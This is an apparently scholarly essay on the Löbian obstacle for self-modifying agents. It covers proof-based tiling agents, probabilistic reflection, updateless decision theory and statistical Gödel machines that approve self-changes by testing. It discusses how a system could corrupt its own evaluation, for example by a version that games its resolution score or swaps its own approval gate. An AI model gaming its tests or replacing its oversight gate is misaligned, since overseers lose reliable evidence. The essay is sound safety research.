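Milawa requires a proof to accept a formula but has an easier test for changing the checker. An agent that follows the two rules described earlier is split in the same way, with one rule for ordinary acts and an easier one for building programs.

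Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered and rejected a split rule in their 2013 draft. They treat a rewrite as one way of building a successor, and building a successor as one of the actions an agent can take in the world, so a separate test for rewrites does not fit. For much the same reason, they wanted an agent to be able to trust a machine it merely finds.

One practical difficulty is defining which acts count as changes to the agent. Replacing the checker in the agent's own memory clearly counts, but the agent might also start a modified copy on a million rented computers. If the copy only searches for proofs, it breaks no rule however much electricity it uses, because using electricity isn't one of its acts. The designers can deal with this by requiring both tests, so that the agent also needs a proof that starting the copy is safe as an outward act.

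That repair doesn't help when the safety of an outward act depends on the successor's judgement. Suppose the controller of a tank can open a valve that somebody must close within the hour, and its successor will choose when to close it by finding a proof in T that closing it at that moment is safe. Opening the valve is an outward act, so the controller needs a proof that opening it is safe. It can prove that the successor will close the valve only at a moment that T proves safe. But to conclude that the moment will in fact be safe, the controller needs the soundness schema of T, which T doesn't contain. The designers could let Safe cover only the time before the next act, but then the controller may open the valve without having shown that there will be a safe moment to close it.

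Milawa doesn't have this problem, because its only external action is to accept a formula, and whether the formula is true doesn't depend on what a later checker will do.

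## Does the limit remain when trust rests on probability or tests?

The controller could not open its valve because it lacked the soundness schema of its own theory T, and a stack has finitely many generations for the same reason. An agent that accepts high probability doesn't need the schema. It only needs to believe that whatever its successor judges very probably safe is very probably safe, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule out that belief.

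### Löb's proof with probabilities

Suppose a theory can describe the probability that an agent assigns to each sentence, and □A means "A has probability at least 0.99". Löb's proof needs the step from □A to □□A. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that this step works here only if the inner □ has a slightly lower threshold. An agent that gives A a probability of at least 0.99 can be almost certain that it gives A at least 0.9899, or 0.98999, but not that it gives A at least 0.99. Demski and colleagues start from this observation.

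The loss is unavoidable because of sentences like G, "the probability assigned to G is less than 0.3". If the agent knew that it assigned exactly 0.29, it would know that G is true, and if it knew that it assigned exactly 0.3, it would know that G is false. But it can consistently assign about 0.3 if it is slightly unsure of its own figure. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that probabilities that allow this slight uncertainty exist.

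Löb's proof uses a sentence S equivalent to "if S has probability at least 0.99, then A". With the slack, the argument proves only "if S has probability at least c, then A" for some c above 0.99, such as 0.9901. This is weaker than S, so the proof stops.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem's probabilistic version. The theory proves that 0 ≠ 1, so it proves that the agent gives "0 ≠ 1" a probability above 0.99. If it also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its denial add up to 1, it proves that the agent gives "0 = 1" a probability below 0.01. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because it proves the condition false. Proving the same statement with "is provable" in place of "has probability at least 0.99" would make the theory inconsistent.

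A theory that escapes the theorem does not by itself provide a working agent. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, the Löbian obstacle remains open until somebody supplies a computable version of the theory and works through a self-modifying agent that uses it.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues prove three theorems about agents that choose acts by expected utility. Such an agent's policy gives an act for every possible observation. A self-modifying act fixes in advance what the agent will do at some other observation. The agent trusts its later decisions if it never strictly prefers a self-modifying act to an ordinary one.

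Their agents follow updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, which rates acts by the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that updates its beliefs on seeing heads will keep its money. Before the toss, it would have preferred to rewrite itself to pay, since being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. An updateless agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it still judges paying by its beliefs from before the toss.

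The first theorem concerns an agent that selects its whole policy in one calculation. In any policy, each self-modifying act can be replaced by a pretence that looks the same from outside, with the later acts that the modification would have forced written directly into the policy. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, a condition Demski and colleagues call fairness, the new policy is worth as much as the old one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent has worked out all its future choices in advance, which the Vingean principle does not allow us to assume.

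The second theorem covers an agent that chooses one act at a time and is uncertain about its other choices. Such an agent can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, and receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability p, whatever it does now, then pressing green has an expected value of $10 × p and pressing red $5 × (1 − p). If p is below 1/3, it presses red, though it would gain by rewriting itself to press green twice. The theorem assumes that such cases do not arise, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

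In their third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. The theorem assumes that a self-modification changes only one other choice and cannot force a further self-modification. It also assumes fairness for individual acts, and that the agent knows its decision rule and expects its choices at any two observations to fit together. The last assumption, "faith in joint argmax", is that the agent expects an act picked by maximising expected utility to turn out at least as good as the best act it can now evaluate, even though it doesn't know which act that will be.

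1. A self-modifying act is worth as much as the matching ordinary act together with the later choice it would have forced.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair of choices.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much from the best ordinary act now, followed by whatever later choice belongs to the best pair.
4. Because its choices fit together and it knows its rule, it expects to make that later choice anyway.
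5. So some ordinary act is at least as good as the self-modifying one.

The argument works the same way at every decision, so the level does not drop from one decision to the next. Faith in joint argmax replaces the soundness schema used for proof-based agents, and it is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their proofs as sketches, and only conjecture that a similar result holds for agents with limited computing power.

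The conclusion also concerns what an agent prefers, not whether it is safe, since an agent with bad beliefs or a bad goal would keep those too. Demski and colleagues expect some restriction on self-modification to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe at any finite time how well a change to infinitely many of its choices has worked.

### Approving a change because it passed tests

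The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose coding agents rewrite their own code, tests each new version on benchmarks and requires no proof that it is better. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) add a guarantee in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their system adopts a change only after tests have shown, with a stated probability of error, that the change raises a fixed score.

Suppose a parent reads the program of a successor that approves changes by testing them. The parent needs to infer that a change that passed the tests is probably good. Hoeffding's inequality supports this inference for any change. For n independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, the average exceeds the true mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The parent can prove the inequality in its own theory and apply it to a successor that uses the same theory and the same tests. It would need the soundness schema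 only if the successor approved changes by proof.

The remaining worry is that errors add up. If every change has a 5 percent chance of being a mistake, an endless line of changes will almost certainly contain mistakes. But the designers can limit the chance of a mistake in change number k to 0.05/2^k. These limits are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on, and they add up to 0.05. The chance that the system ever makes a mistake is at most their sum, so it stays at or below 5 percent however many changes follow. Each generation can follow the same rule by using half of the error allowance that remains.

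A number can be halved forever without reaching zero, but a descending sequence of ordinals always ends. Numbering the levels of the stack 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on would not remove the limit, because each theory would still have to prove that the next one can be trusted, and the endless sequences of that kind were inconsistent or proved falsehoods. Shares of error don't depend on one another in this way, so the bound on the first change holds whatever happens to the second.

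### What the evidence costs

If the error budget is to cover an endless series of changes, each change needs more tests than the one before. Certifying a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.02 with error α takes ln(1/α)/0.0008 fresh tests under Hoeffding's inequality, so each halving of the error adds about 870 tests. Wu and colleagues suggest shrinking the error more slowly, giving change k an error of 0.05/[k(k+1)], which also adds up to 0.05 over all changes.

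| Change | Tests if the share is 0.05/2^k | Tests if the share is 0.05/[k(k+1)] |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 20th | 21,100 | 11,300 |
| 1,000th | 870,000 | 21,000 |

With the slower schedule, the thousandth change needs about as much testing as the twentieth does when each share is half the previous one. Failed attempts also use up shares, so a system that proposes many bad changes needs more testing for the good ones.

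These figures are for one score. Comparing an old and a new version with the same accuracy takes four times as many tests, or about 18,400 for the first change, because each difference lies between −1 and 1. Even then, a real improvement of 0.02 could easily fail through bad luck. By Wu and colleagues' bound, about 66,700 tests are enough for it to pass with 95 percent probability. For an improvement half as large, the bound gives four times as many tests.

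Hoeffding's inequality also requires the designers to fix the number of tests beforehand. A different method lets the system look at the results after every test. The system starts with a capital of 1 and bets part of it on each test that the new version will do better. If the new version is no better, the capital does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The first change passes when the capital reaches 40. If α halves with each change, the twentieth needs a capital of about 21 million. When the new version is a real improvement, the capital grows exponentially, so it reaches that level after a moderate number of further tests.

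Skipping this extra work is risky. Wu and colleagues simulated a program that repeatedly adjusts how finely it computes integrals and adopts any change that looks better on eight sampled tasks. At one setting of the required accuracy, the program adopted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about endless budgets. He considers a gate that classifies a proposed change as safe or unsafe from some measured features, which safe and unsafe changes can share. If the permitted error falls quickly enough, like 1/k², the gate accepts only finitely many good changes on average, even in an endless run. In his example, the features of safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on average. If the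 permitted error is one in a million at each of a million steps, the best possible gate accepts about 87 good changes.

The two results are compatible because Scrivens's gate has a fixed amount of evidence about each change, while the gate of Wu and colleagues keeps testing until it has enough. A test-based system can therefore keep improving only as long as it has the resources to gather more evidence. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, which studies the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. They conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far a harness can improve.

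A system can use less strict tests if it tolerates some mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected proportion of bad changes among the accepted ones, and each accepted change allows the system a little more error later. In experiments on question answering and programming, a rule that accepted any change with a higher score was compared with this method. Of the changes the rule accepted, 45.59 percent made the system worse, against 2.78 percent with the method. The method suits a system that can undo a bad prompt much better than it suits a dangerous system, because a 5 percent proportion over endlessly many changes still permits endlessly many bad ones. It also doesn't count losses below a chosen tolerance, and many small losses can add up to a large one.

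### When tests stop being evidence

All these guarantees assume that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will face. That assumption fails when the system can influence its own tests. Suppose an agent answers customers' questions and is scored on the share it resolves. If a new version is so curt that customers with hard questions stop writing, its score rises while its service gets worse. The assumption also fails if the system writes its own test questions, or tunes itself to a fixed set it has seen many times. Gao and colleagues reuse a fixed set and correct for this by requiring stronger evidence, but their guarantee then depends on an assumed limit to how far reuse can inflate the scores.

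This problem is central to Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026). His system keeps the language model fixed, allows changes only to the harness and a small steering component, and counts each change against a fixed error budget. He points out that the usual theorems assume data and evaluators that don't depend on the learner. When a system produces its own data and evaluators, the bounds may still hold, but nobody has certified them, and he leaves this as an open conjecture.

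On 52 software repair tasks, his methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. Certifying a gain of 4 in 52 at 5 percent error would take about 1,000 tests by Hoeffding's inequality.

A fair sample is still not enough if the score omits something important. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of programs for a test with a time limit. The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to score. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and stops solving another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, and the number of tasks solved has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

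Rare disasters are harder to catch, because one that happens once in a million uses hardly changes an average score. A system would need about three million fresh tests without a disaster to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than that. The agents that relied on proofs were supposed to rule out such events altogether.

### Where the Löbian difficulty went

Some 2026 papers on the limits of self-improvement mention the Löbian difficulty or research on it, but most of them don't have to solve it. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses Löb's theorem to show that a theory cannot verify itself without restriction, which is the difficulty the stack was designed to get around.

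Moser and colleagues mention the Löbian obstacle as related work, but they prove a different limit. For any automatic gate that always reaches a decision, they construct a program that runs the gate on the program's own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So no such gate can accept all improvements and nothing else, even if it uses random numbers. This limits which changes a gate can recognise, not how many generations it can approve. A gate that accepts only proved improvements never accepts a change wrongly if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

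Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, list MIRI's tiling agents among the kinds of formal verification that they think self-examining systems will need. They also prove that the kind of program they study can eventually rewrite every part of itself, and conclude that the safeguards must lie outside what the system can change. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with a fixed interface, isolated test environments and a check that admits only edits to the harness. Wu and colleagues also protect the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget, and require a separate argument for any change to them.

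If the system could replace its own gate, the old difficulty would return. Suppose it may install a new gate whenever T proves that the gate's error stays within its share. To trust every later gate, a parent must infer "this gate is reliable" from "T proves that this gate is reliable", which again requires a soundness axiom about T. The system could instead test the new gate on changes already known to be bad. To show with 95 percent confidence that the gate's error is below the twentieth halving share, it would need about 63 million such changes, and the gate would have to reject every one.
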